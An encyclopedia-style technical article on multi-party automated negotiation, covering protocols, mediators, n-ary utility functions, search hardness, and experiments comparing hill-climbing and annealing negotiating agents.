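# Multi-party automated negotiation: protocols, mediators and n-ary utility functions

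## What multi-party automated negotiation is

Multi-party automated negotiation is a field of computer science that studies software agents that bargain on behalf of three or more people, firms or other parties to reach one agreement for all of them. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes negotiation as a joint search by several agents. Each agent starts with a set of agreements it would accept, and the agents propose agreements to one another until enough of them accept the same one or the rules end the talks. Likely uses listed in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues) include household devices that renegotiate energy contracts, neighbours who trade stored electricity, and connected devices that bargain over the use of sensitive data. The field takes its standards for a good agreement mostly from economics and game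 theory, and many of its methods for finding one from mathematical optimization.

### An example with three firms

A battery maker, a bicycle assembler and a retailer are planning an electric bicycle. They must agree whether the batteries arrive in March or May, whether the assembler pays €300 or €350 per battery, and whether the cells are standard or premium quality. Delivery date, price and quality are *issues*, each with a set of possible values. A *contract* assigns one value to every issue, such as "March, €350, standard". Three issues with two values each make eight possible contracts.

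A *utility function* gives each contract a number that says how good it is for one party. In this example a firm's utility is the sum of its points for the three values chosen:

| | March | May | €300 | €350 | Standard | Premium | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 0 | 15 | 0 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Assembler | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Retailer | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

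The *reservation value* is the lowest utility at which a party prefers an agreement to no agreement. The maker's is 30, perhaps because it could sell its batteries elsewhere, and it will refuse any contract worth less. For simplicity, each firm in this example also gets its reservation value if the talks fail.

Adding up points in this way is common in the field, but it assumes that the issues are independent. They would not be if, say, the retailer valued premium cells only when they arrived in time for the spring season. Dependencies like this cause most of the difficulty discussed below.

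This table shows the results for the eight contracts. The last column gives the Nash product, explained below, for the contracts that leave every firm above its reservation value.

| Contract | Maker | Assembler | Retailer | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, €300, standard | 50 | 70 | 70 | 190 | 50,000 |
| March, €350, standard | 85 | 50 | 60 | 195 | 66,000 |
| March, €300, premium | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | – |
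| March, €350, premium | 35 | 80 | 90 | 205 | 21,000 |
| May, €300, standard | 65 | 20 | 10 | 95 | – |
| May, €350, standard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| May, €300, premium | 15 | 50 | 40 | 105 | – |
| May, €350, premium | 50 | 30 | 30 | 110 | 2,000 |

A contract is *Pareto-optimal* when no other contract is better for one party and worse for none. All three firms would sign "May, €350, premium", but it isn't Pareto-optimal, because "March, €300, standard" gives the maker the same 50 points and the other two firms 70 each instead of 30. Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement. "May, €350, standard" meets it because any change would hurt the maker, but it leaves the other two firms with nothing.

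*Social welfare* is the sum of the parties' utilities, and "March, €350, premium" has the highest, at 35 + 80 + 90 = 205. The *Nash product* multiplies the parties' gains over what they get without agreement. For the same contract, the gains are 5, 60 and 70, so the product is 21,000. "March, €350, standard" has gains of 55, 30 and 40 and a product of 66,000, the highest of the eight. The two measures rank the contracts differently because a gain close to zero for any one party sharply lowers the product. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product for two bargainers from a short list of assumptions about rational agreement, and later work applies it to larger groups.

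The table also shows why parties usually do better when they settle their issues together. Suppose the firms are considering "May, €350, premium". The maker would lose 15 points if delivery moved to March, so it refuses. The assembler and the retailer would each lose 30 points if the cells were standard, so they refuse that change. Making both changes at once leaves all three better off, with 85, 50 and 60 points. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) calls settling issues together a package deal, and attributes such trades to differences in how the parties weight the issues. Here, the maker cares most about the cells and the retailer cares most about the date.

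### Protocols, strategies and mediators

A *protocol* is the set of rules saying who may propose, vote, bid or accept, and when a contract becomes binding. A *strategy* is the way one party chooses its moves within those rules. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) formally defines the stacked alternating offers protocol. Suppose the firms use it, and the maker opens with its favourite, "May, €350, standard". The assembler may accept, make a different offer or walk away. It offers "March, €300, standard". If the retailer and then the maker accept, the contract binds all three. Under the same protocol, an assembler with a more stubborn strategy would have offered "March, €300, premium", worth 100 points to it, and waited for the others to give way.

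Some protocols add a *mediator*, a neutral agent that proposes contracts or combines bids and has no stake in the result. The main reason for having one, given in *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations* (Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, 2010), is that the parties can be as selfish as they like while the mediator looks after social welfare. In that paper's protocol, the mediator picks the final contract, but only from contracts that every party has already declared acceptable. A mediator can also collect more information from the parties than whether they accept or reject an offer. Jennings and colleagues point out that when agents can only accept or reject, the proposer doesn't learn why an offer failed or how to change the next one.

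### How it differs from auctions, votes and separate deals

Auctions also bring many parties together under fixed rules, but they divide goods among winners. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, observes that the outcome of an auction is usually just a collection of two-party deals between the auctioneer and different bidders. Combinatorial auctions let bidders bid on bundles of goods, so they can handle preferences where one item's value depends on another. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues object that these auctions apply only to allocating resources. A delivery date can't be allocated among the three firms, because if the batteries arrive in March, they arrive in March for all of them.

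A vote also gives everyone the same outcome, but a majority can bind the minority. In the example, the assembler and the retailer both like "March, €300, premium" best, so it would win by two votes to one and leave the maker with zero, well below its reservation value. In a negotiation, the maker could refuse. Negotiations also tend to have many more options than votes. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* contrasts a presidential election, which has a handful of candidates, with decisions whose options are combinations of values on many issues. Voting theorists study both kinds, so the number of options doesn't cleanly separate the two fields.

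Multi-party negotiation also differs from a set of separate two-party deals. *Bargaining Chips Coordinating One to Many Concurrent Composite Negotiations* studies a buyer who needs red, green and blue chips from three different sellers, where any one deal can fall through while the others stand. Pairwise deals can miss agreements that a group would find. Endriss imagines three agents in a circle, each holding its second-favourite item. Each agent likes its left-hand neighbour's item best and its right-hand neighbour's item least. Any two-way swap would give one agent its favourite and the other its least favourite, so the second agent refuses. If all three pass their items to the right at once, each gets its favourite.

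Any party can usually block a deal by refusing it, but there are exceptions. *MOPaC* (2022) describes a protocol that lets a large enough subset of the agents make a deal among themselves while the rest keep negotiating or leave with nothing.

### Why checking every contract fails

Lopez-Carmona and colleagues write a negotiation domain as ⟨X, D, Ag, U⟩. X is the list of n issues, and D is the list of their domains, the sets of values each issue can take. Ag is the set of m agents, and U contains one utility function per agent, which maps each contract to a real number. The number of contracts is the product of the sizes of the n domains, so it grows exponentially with the number of issues.

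Three yes/no issues give eight possible contracts, which fit in a table. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) point out in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* that 50 yes/no issues give about 10¹⁵ contracts, and that real contracts can have tens to hundreds of issues. Their experiments used 100 yes/no issues, or about 10³⁰ contracts. A computer that scored a billion contracts a second for a single party would need about 13 days to score them all with 50 issues, and some 40 trillion years with 100. Allowing more values per issue also increases the number of contracts, and 15 issues with ten values each are enough to reach 10¹⁵.

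Much research avoids the problem by using small domains. The test scenarios of Aydoğan and colleagues had between 216 and 2,304 contracts. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) studies a strategy that begins by sorting every contract from best to worst, which is easy at that scale but infeasible with 10¹⁵ contracts. A strategy's success in small domains is therefore weak evidence that it will work in large ones.

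Even a large set of possible contracts is easy to search when issues are independent, because anyone who knows all the utility functions can find the contract with the highest sum one issue at a time. In the example, March is worth 110 points in total to the firms against 15 for May, €350 is worth 35 against 30, and premium cells are worth 60 against 50. Three comparisons give "March, €350, premium", and 50 yes/no issues would take 50 comparisons. This method no longer works when the value of one issue depends on the choice made for another.

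### Why utility functions stay private, and partly unknown

The shortcut also requires someone to know everyone's utility function. Nash's theory assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. Work on automated negotiation generally assumes the opposite, and the example shows why a party would keep its utility function private. If the assembler and the retailer knew that the maker would settle for 30 points, they could hold out for "March, €350, premium", which gives the maker 35, and turn down the contract that gives it 85. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2008), in *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations*, note that a party whose utilities become known is also at a disadvantage in its next negotiations.

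A party may also lack a complete utility function. Baarslag and colleagues describe how hard it is to get one from a human user. People struggle to put their preferences into words and tire of being asked. Their answers also shift with the framing, so someone can reverse a preference between two outcomes depending on whether they look like gains or losses. Even an agent with an exact formula for its utility may not know which contracts score highest, because finding them means searching the same enormous space. With complicated enough preferences, even computing the utility of a single proposal can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

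### The main families of protocol

Most of the protocols in this field belong to one of five families. In single-text mediation, which Klein and colleagues turned into software, a mediator proposes a draft contract, the parties vote on it, and the mediator revises it. For issues that vary continuously, such as a price, *Interactive Multiple-Criteria Methods for Reaching Pareto Optimal Agreements in Negotiations* (Ehtamo and Hämäläinen, 2001) discusses methods that look for joint gains, for instance by finding a direction of change that benefits every party and moving the draft along it. In the bidding approach of *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein), each party sends the mediator the regions of the contract space that it would accept, with a value for each, and the mediator looks for overlaps. Turn-taking protocols need no mediator, and Aguilera-Luzon and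 colleagues call the stacked alternating offers protocol the most widely adopted one for more than two parties. The newest family uses language models, either as mediators working in ordinary language or as negotiators. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), for example, keeps alternating offers but replaces the hand-coded strategies of earlier work with language-model agents.

### How researchers judge a protocol

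The *optimality rate* is the social welfare that a protocol reaches, divided by the highest welfare that an optimizer finds with full information. If the three firms stopped at "May, €350, premium", their rate would be 110/205, or about 54%. The highest welfare is often an estimate. Fujita and colleagues could not search their larger domains exhaustively, so they estimated it with simulated annealing, an approximate search method. If that search missed the true optimum, the reported rates are too high.

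Rates from different papers may not be comparable either, because Fujita and colleagues add utilities while Lopez-Carmona and colleagues multiply them. "March, €350, premium" scores 100% by the sum but only 32% by the Nash product.

The *failure rate* is the share of negotiations that end without agreement, and it should be reported with any optimality rate that covers only successful runs. Lowering it tends to take more computation, which researchers measure by counting, for example, messages or combinations of bids. Four parties with 50 bids each give a mediator 6.25 million combinations to check. An early bidding protocol limited the number of bids to keep the computation manageable, and Fujita and colleagues found that with this limit it failed about 40% of the time with five agents and seven issues.

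Disclosure is harder to measure. Fujita and colleagues count the contracts whose utility a party has revealed, and treat each as one unit of lost privacy. There are two standard tests for honesty. A protocol is *incentive-compatible* if telling the truth is a party's best choice whenever the others tell the truth too, and *strategy-proof* if telling the truth is the best choice whatever the others do.

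Fairness concerns how the gains are divided. One measure Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues mention is how far an agreement is from the one with the highest Nash product. "March, €350, premium" does badly on this measure despite its high social welfare, because the retailer gains 70 points and the maker gains 5.

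## N-ary utility functions and why they are hard to search

In an example from Ito and colleagues, engineers designing a car can't simply add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine, because the carburettor's value depends on the engine. A utility function for such a choice needs terms that cover several issues together. A term that covers n issues is *n-ary*, and n is its order. A unary term covers one issue, a binary term two and a ternary term three. Because n is the number of issues, not parties, a binary term can appear in a negotiation among ten parties.

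### Single issues and pairs

The retailer in the bicycle example has a *linear additive* utility function. Let a be 1 if the batteries arrive in March and 0 if they arrive in May. Let b be 1 for a price of €300 and 0 for €350, and let c be 1 for premium cells and 0 for standard ones. The retailer's utility is then

U = 60a + 10b + 30c

Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, write the general form for n yes/no issues as

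U(x₁, …, xₙ) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 or 0 and αᵢ is the weight of issue i. A party with this kind of utility can choose its best contract one issue at a time, and it can't get stuck on the way. If a contract isn't the best one, changing some single issue will improve it.

If the retailer values premium cells only with March delivery, its utility becomes 60a + 10b + 30ac, and the last term adds 30 points only if a and c are both 1. Klein and colleagues keep all such terms in an *influence matrix* H, and calculate the utility of a contract as

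U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

Here Sᵢ is 1 if the contract contains clause i and 0 if it doesn't, and Hᵢⱼ is the utility that clauses i and j add or remove when both are present. The diagonal entries hold the values of single clauses, because Sᵢ × Sᵢ = Sᵢ. The sum includes every pair of different clauses twice, so the retailer's 30 points for March and premium cells could be entered as two 15s. With 100 issues, the matrix describes a utility function over 10³⁰ contracts with only 10,000 entries.

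### Three or more issues at once

The matrix cannot represent a preference that depends on three issues together. Suppose the retailer could run a spring promotion, worth another 20 points, but only with March delivery, a price of €300 and premium cells. This adds the term 20abc, which no combination of a constant, single-issue weights and pair weights can reproduce. The promotion is worth 0 when none of the three conditions holds, so the constant must be 0. It is also worth 0 when exactly one holds, so the weight of each single issue must be 0, and when exactly two hold, so the weights of the pairs ab, ac and bc must be 0. The formula then gives 0 instead of 20 when all three hold.

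The same reasoning works for any number of yes/no issues. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) uses it to prove that a given utility function can be written as a weighted sum of such products in only one way. A modeller could still avoid the ternary term by merging date and quality into a single issue with four values, but merged issues have more values, and merging ten yes/no issues produces one issue with 1,024.

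A utility function is *k-additive* if none of its terms covers more than k issues. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains*, define this for agents that trade bundles of goods. For contracts, let R be the set of clauses that a contract contains:

u(R) = Σ α_T, summed over every subset T of R with at most k members

The weight α_T is the utility that the clauses in T add when they are all present, beyond what smaller groups of them add. Linear utilities are 1-additive, utilities given by the influence matrix are 2-additive, and the utility of the retailer with its promotion is 3-additive. If k equals the number of issues, the formula can express any utility function over yes/no issues.

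*Möbius inversion* recovers the weights from the utilities by alternately adding and subtracting them. For a pair of clauses, it takes the utility with both, subtracts the utility with each one alone and adds the utility with neither. Before the promotion and at a price of €350, the retailer gets 90 points with March and premium cells, 60 with March alone, 0 with premium cells alone and 0 with neither. The weight of the pair is therefore 90 − 60 − 0 + 0 = 30.

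A small k keeps the description short. For 50 yes/no issues, not counting the constant, a linear utility function has 50 weights, a 2-additive one has up to 1,275, a 3-additive one has up to 20,875, and an unrestricted one has about 10¹⁵. Chevaleyre and colleagues also give a psychological reason to expect a small k. The larger a group of items, the harder it is to estimate what owning the whole group adds to owning its parts.

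Some simple preferences still need a very large k. In an example from the same paper, an agent gets 1 point for any single item and 0 for any other bundle. With 20 items, the k-additive formula for this agent needs a non-zero weight for each of the 1,048,575 non-empty bundles.

### Weighted constraints

Many protocols for more than two parties use *weighted constraints* instead. A constraint consists of a range of values for each issue and a number of points. A contract earns the points if all of its values fall inside the ranges, and its utility is the total from all the constraints it satisfies. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues write this as

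u(s) = Σ u(c), summed over every constraint c that contract s satisfies

The retailer might have a constraint worth 40 points for delivery between 1 and 20 March at a price of up to €320. A contract with delivery on 21 March gets none of the 40 points, however low the price. If each issue is a dimension of the contract space, the ranges of a constraint define a box in that space. The order of the constraint is the number of issues it limits. On every other issue, the box covers all possible values.

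Lopez-Carmona and colleagues illustrate the idea with two issues and three constraints. C1 limits only the first issue and is worth 5. C2 and C3 limit both issues and are worth 10 and 12. Contract x satisfies both C1 and C2, so its utility is 5 + 10 = 15. Contract y satisfies only C1, so its utility is 5. C3 is worth the most, but it overlaps neither of the others, so the best contracts are those where C1 and C2 overlap.

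On yes/no issues, the k-additive form with k = n can express every utility function that constraints can, but constraints are sometimes much shorter. The agent that wants exactly one of 20 items needs only 20 constraints, each of which requires one item and rules out the other 19. Constraints are also convenient for issues like dates and prices, since one range can replace a long list of values. Enough constraints can describe any utility function that has no negative values, if necessary by giving each contract its own box.

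Constraints can also serve as offers in bidding protocols, where a box narrows the search much more than a single proposed contract does.

### Why changing one issue at a time fails

Suppose a carmaker chooses between an old and a new engine, and between an old and a new carburettor. The old parts work together and the new parts work together better, but a mixed pair doesn't fit:

| | Old carburettor | New carburettor |
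|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 5 | 0 |
| New engine | 0 | 10 |

If the current contract has both old parts, changing only one lowers the utility from 5 to 0. *Hill-climbing*, a search that changes one issue at a time and accepts only improvements, will stop there and never find the contract worth 10. This contract is a *local optimum*, better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Klein and colleagues found that hill-climbing reached 98% of the best social welfare with independent issues but 87% with pairwise dependencies.

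Higher-order constraints can make the trap much larger. Suppose the car has 20 parts, each old or new. One constraint gives 5 points if all 20 are old, another gives 10 points if all 20 are new, and every mixture is worth 0. Starting from all old parts, changing 19 of them is as bad as changing one. Only one of the 1,048,575 other contracts is an improvement, and a search has to change all 20 issues at once to reach it. In general, moving from one n-ary constraint to another can take n simultaneous changes.

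A high order doesn't always cause this problem. A constraint can cover 20 issues and still be easy to satisfy if its ranges are wide. The problem would also disappear if each new part were worth something by itself, because each change would then improve the contract a little.

A large trap doesn't require high-order terms either. Chevaleyre and colleagues construct one in which no term covers more than two items. One agent doesn't care about any of n items. The other gets 1 point for owning item 1, but then loses a point for every other item it owns. At the start, the first agent has item 1 and the second has all the rest, so their total utility is 0. The total is higher only if the second agent has item 1 and nothing else. If every deal must make both agents better off, counting any payment between them, they can reach that allocation only by exchanging all n items in a single deal. They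 could otherwise hand over the unwanted items one at a time, but self-interested agents have no reason to agree to those steps because they gain nothing from them.

Having several parties adds to the difficulty, because a change that takes one party out of its trap may be a loss for another.

### Ruggedness and correlation length

A utility function is *rugged* if it has many narrow peaks, so that similar contracts can have very different values. Researchers measure ruggedness with the *correlation length*. They take pairs of contracts that are a given distance apart and calculate the correlation between their utilities. On a smooth function, the correlation is close to 1 for short distances and declines slowly as the distance grows. The correlation length is the shortest distance at which the correlation falls below a threshold, usually 0.5.

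Lopez-Carmona and colleagues generated random utility functions with six issues and found that narrower constraints shorten the correlation length. The average length was 5.9 when each constraint accepted between three and seven values on an issue, and 2.8 when it accepted only one or two. With the narrower constraints, a good contract therefore gives much less information about the contracts around it.

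The difference in width between constraints grows with each issue they cover. Six issues with ten values each make a million possible contracts. A constraint that allows five values on every issue accepts 15,625 of them, but one that allows only two accepts 64.

Ruggedness depends partly on the search method, because the method determines which contracts count as close. If a search always replaces the engine and the carburettor together, the table above contains no trap. The same utility function can be smooth for one algorithm and rugged for another, so a correlation length means little unless the researcher defines a step.

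Utility functions made of constraints are also hard to search because many standard optimization methods follow a function's slope upwards. The utility is flat inside each region and jumps at the edge, so these methods have no slope to follow.

A search is also more likely to find the highest peaks if they are wide. Klein and colleagues expect the highest peaks of nonlinear utility functions to be the widest as well. Narrow constraints make this less likely, because the highest utilities occur where many constraints overlap, and the overlap can't be wider than the narrowest constraint in it.

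### Finding one party's best contract can be NP-hard

Lopez-Carmona and colleagues turn the constraints into a graph to show why even a party's own favourite contract is hard to find. Each constraint becomes a node weighted by its points. An edge joins two nodes if no contract can satisfy both constraints. In the example with three constraints, C3 is joined to C1 and C2, which aren't joined to each other.

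The best contract corresponds to the heaviest group of nodes in which no two are joined. Here that group is C1 and C2, with a weight of 15. Checking the constraints in pairs is enough, because if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share at least one contract. One such contract sets each issue to the highest of the boxes' lower limits, which lies inside every box's range for that issue. Finding the heaviest group with no joined nodes is called the *maximum weight independent set* problem, and it is NP-hard.

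This shows only that a method for the graph problem would also find the best contract. Showing that finding the contract is just as hard requires turning any graph into a set of constraints, which can be done by creating one constraint per node and one yes/no issue per edge. If an edge joins nodes A and B, constraint A requires "yes" on that issue, constraint B requires "no" and all the others accept either. Two constraints then conflict exactly when an edge joins their nodes. A fast method that always found the best contract would therefore solve every case of the graph problem quickly too.

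Uckelman and colleagues show that the problem is easy for linear utilities but NP-complete (roughly, as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check) once terms can cover two issues. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of satisfying as many two-part conditions as possible. The influence matrix of Klein and colleagues is also in the hard class if it can contain negative entries.

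The difficulty comes from conflicts between terms, where earning the points for one means giving up the points for another. Dependencies between issues aren't enough to make the problem hard. If every term has a positive weight and rewards only the presence of clauses, the best contract contains every clause, even if each term covers ten issues.

The difficulty also depends on the number of issues, n. With l constraints, a party only has to check contracts in which each issue's value is the lower limit of some constraint's range. There are at most lⁿ of these, which is manageable for two or three issues but impractical for 30. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and graph methods can be much faster when few issues depend on each other.

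In practice, agents settle for good contracts instead of the best one. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) considers agents that run on small devices such as phones. Ten issues with ten values each give 10¹⁰ possible offers. That is too many for a phone to score or store, and its owner's preferences might change before it finished. The agents use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good offers, to collect a limited number of offers that are valuable and different from one another.

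A mediator who knew every party's utility function would face the same kind of problem. Adding up the parties' utilities combines all their constraints into one longer list, so the contract with the highest social welfare is the best contract for that list.

### Where the constraints come from

Someone has to supply the constraints and their weights. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues imagine a trade fair where sellers' agents negotiate with agents on passing visitors' phones, and suggest that the agents learn their owners' preferences from questionnaires and past experience. The deals are only recommendations, and a visitor who finds one promising can renegotiate it at the seller's stand. This is a sensible precaution, because an agent with a slightly wrong utility function can find a contract that scores well but doesn't suit its owner.

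Lopez-Carmona and colleagues argue that constraints make it easier to obtain preferences efficiently. This is plausible for the conditions, since people often say things like "I'd pay more if it came in March". The weights are harder to obtain, because a retailer who says that premium cells in March are worth 40 points might mean 40 in total, or 40 on top of what March delivery is already worth. The formula adds the weights of all satisfied constraints, so treating a total of 40 as an addition would count the value of March delivery twice.

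There is little evidence on how well people can do this. In *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang write that one topic worth investigating is how closely a formal language matches the way people know their own preferences, and that researchers have rarely studied it.

An agent could ask about whole contracts instead of asking for weights. Robu and Klein distinguish value queries, which ask for the utility of a contract, from comparison queries, which ask which of two contracts is better. Comparisons are probably easier for a person to answer, but the number of questions is a problem either way. Exhaustive search over n yes/no issues takes 2ⁿ value queries, which is 1,024 for ten issues.

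Most experiments avoid these difficulties by generating utility functions at random. Klein and colleagues fill each party's influence matrix with random numbers between −1 and +1. As a result, the issues in practically all of the 4,950 pairs among 100 issues affect each other, which seems unlikely for a real contract. The delivery date may change the value of the cells' quality, but probably not the value of the clause about which court hears disputes.

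Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *Scalable Negotiation Protocol based on Issue-Grouping for Highly Nonlinear Situation*, say that sparse dependencies are more common in real negotiations, but they give no data. They describe their test cases as based on real-life negotiation, but they too link issues at random, first within small groups and then between the groups. In their experiments, a constraint is worth at most 100 points times the number of issues it covers, so a constraint on five issues can be worth five times as much as a constraint on one. This gives large dependencies a lot of influence, so it wouldn't represent well a buyer who cares mainly about price and has a few minor preferences about combinations.

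Robu and Klein use more varied patterns of dependency, taken from research on networks. In some of their utility graphs every pair of issues is equally likely to be linked, and others follow the small-world and scale-free patterns found in many social and technical networks. Robu and Klein argue that these structures match areas such as logistics and electricity markets. That is a reasonable guess, but the links between warehouses in a supply network needn't resemble the links between issues in a warehouse owner's preferences.

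Random utilities also leave out ordinary features of bargaining. A buyer almost always prefers a lower price, but a random constraint may add utility for prices from €320 to €340 but none for €300. Real parties' preferences are related to each other. Buyers and sellers want opposite things on price, and both may want reliable delivery. If researchers generate each party's utility function independently, they lose these relationships and a realistic picture of how much the parties can gain by cooperating. A protocol's success on random functions is good evidence that it can cope with a certain level of ruggedness, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve a real contract.

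Some applications don't require anyone to invent or describe the dependencies. *Multi-Agent Nonlinear Negotiation for Wi-Fi Channel Assignment*, by de la Hoz, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, applies nonlinear negotiation to one of them. Nearby networks interfere with each other when they use the same channel, so the value of a channel to one network depends on what its neighbours choose, and engineers can measure that interference directly.

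## Mediators that revise a single draft contract

Human mediators dealt with long contracts with many linked issues well before software did. One of their methods is the *single negotiating text*, in which the parties all comment on one draft instead of trading rival proposals. A mediator hears what each party wants, writes the draft, collects criticism and revises it, often many times. When further changes no longer seem to help, the mediator asks each party to accept or reject the draft.

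### From diplomacy to software

Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* credits the method to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who described it with William Ury in *Getting to Yes*. Other accounts credit the international lawyer Louis Sohn. Its best-known use was at Camp David in 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel. Carter kept control of a text that went through more than twenty drafts, according to a member of the American team at the failed Camp David summit of 2000, writing for the Carnegie Endowment.

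The method has also worked with far more than two parties. In 1975 more than a hundred countries met in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on the law of the sea. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes six weeks of deadlock, after which the delegations asked the chairmen of the three committees to write a single text reflecting everyone's views as far as possible. A United Nations record dates the decision to 18 April. Lake doubted that the session had much improved the prospects of a treaty, but the conference adopted one in 1982.

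Famous successes are weak evidence for a method, because failures attract less attention. *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits Fisher's advice with helping the Camp David negotiations, but adds that most of his interventions probably did not succeed.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa discussed the procedure in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), which Klein and colleagues cite as the source for their software version. It works as follows:

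1. The mediator generates a random contract.
2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If every agent accepts, the contract becomes the current draft. The mediator flips one randomly chosen issue and proposes the result.
4. If any agent rejects, the mediator returns to the last draft that everyone accepted and flips one issue of that draft instead.
5. After a fixed number of proposals, the last draft that everyone accepted becomes the agreement.

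This mediator has much less information than Carter had. It receives only the agents' votes, and it picks the next change blindly. The advantage is that each agent only has to compare two contracts that differ in one issue, whereas finding its own best contract can be NP-hard.

### What two hill-climbers miss

Klein and colleagues tested the loop with two agents and 100 yes/no issues, generating new influence matrices for every run. In these experiments, hill-climbers reached 98% of the best social welfare with independent issues and 87% with pairwise dependencies. In a typical run with dependencies, the mediator found only two changes that both agents liked.

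The 98% result doesn't hold for every negotiation with independent issues. The three firms in the bicycle example have independent issues, yet hill-climbing can fail badly there. If the first draft is "May, €350, premium", every change to a single issue hurts at least one firm, so the draft never changes and the firms end with 54% of the best social welfare. A single hill-climber can't get stuck on independent issues, but a group can, because any member can block a change that hurts it, even if the change would help the others much more.

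To estimate the size of the effect, suppose two parties have independent issues, and each party's weight for each clause is a random number between −1 and +1. The best contract includes a clause whenever the two weights total more than zero, which is worth an average of 1/3 of a point per clause. Two hill-climbers will add every clause they both like and drop every clause they both dislike. Where they disagree, the clause stays as it was in the random first draft, which is worth nothing on average. Their contract is therefore worth an average of 1/4 of a point per clause, or 75% of the optimum. Klein and colleagues do not say how they generated their independent issues, so their agents' interests may have been more closely aligned than in this example.

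Blocking probably also explains much of the loss when issues depend on each other. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) report in a companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, that a single agent climbing its own utility function reached about 97% of what a more powerful optimizer found. Local optima therefore reduce a single agent's utility only slightly. In a further test, described in the first article, two hill-climbers voted for any change that raised their combined utility, and both ended up better off than when each considered only its own utility.

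The companion article also tested ordinary bargaining, in which each agent starts from its own approximately best contract and concedes step by step. With dependent issues, this averaged 94% of optimal, compared with 87% for hill-climbers with a mediator. The comparison is rough because the article's examples of ordinary bargaining have 40 issues instead of 100. Still, a single draft doesn't seem to help much if the agents accept only improvements.

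### Annealing agents and the prisoner's dilemma

An *annealer* sometimes accepts a contract that is worse for it. It uses *simulated annealing*, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal, and accepts a proposal with probability

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−loss/T))

The loss is the utility the agent would give up compared with the last accepted draft, and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. If the proposal is an improvement, the loss is negative and the probability is 1. The first article prints max instead of min, which must be a misprint, because an agent following that formula would accept every proposal and the companion article has min.

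In the earlier car example, a hill-climber never replaces only the old engine, because that loses 5 points. An annealer makes this change with probability 37% when T is 5, but only 0.7% when T is 1. Early in the negotiation it can therefore accept worse contracts on the way to a better one, and by the end it behaves like a hill-climber.

Klein and colleagues paired the two kinds of agent in every combination. The first two numbers in each cell below measure how close the final contract came to the best possible one for agent 1 and for agent 2. The number in brackets is the optimality rate for social welfare.

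| | Agent 2 hill-climbs | Agent 2 anneals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hill-climbs | 0.73 / 0.74 (0.86) | 0.99 / 0.51 (0.86) |
| Agent 1 anneals | 0.51 / 0.99 (0.86) | 0.84 / 0.84 (0.98) |

Each agent is better off hill-climbing than annealing, whatever the other does. It gets 0.73 instead of 0.51 against a hill-climber, and 0.99 instead of 0.84 against an annealer. Two self-interested agents will therefore both hill-climb and get about 0.73 each, although they would each get 0.84 if both annealed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The same group had already found social dilemmas of this sort in an earlier simulation, reported in *Simple negotiating agents in complex games* (Faratin, Klein and colleagues, 2001).

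The mixed pairing is so lopsided because an annealer at a high temperature accepts almost anything. Only the hill-climber's votes then have much effect, so the draft moves towards a peak of the hill-climber's utility function. By the time the annealer becomes selective, the draft is far from any contract that would be good for the annealer. These concessions don't raise social welfare, which is 0.86 with either one annealer or none.

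### Why more cautious agents don't solve it

If agents could verify each other's strategies in advance, they could agree to anneal. Asking an opponent which strategy it uses doesn't work, because a hill-climber gains by claiming to be an annealer. An agent can watch how often its opponent accepts, since annealers accept many more proposals than hill-climbers do. But Klein and colleagues found that this difference becomes clear only after several hundred proposals. That is too late to prevent most of the harm, because the first 100 proposals determine between 40% and 60% of the final social welfare.

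They also tested a "tit-for-tat" agent, which starts as an annealer and switches to hill-climbing if its opponent turns out to be a hill-climber. This table shows the points an agent earned with each strategy:

| Agent's strategy | Against a hill-climber | Against an annealer | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Annealing | 180 | 550 | 550 |
| Tit-for-tat | 340 | 550 | 550 |

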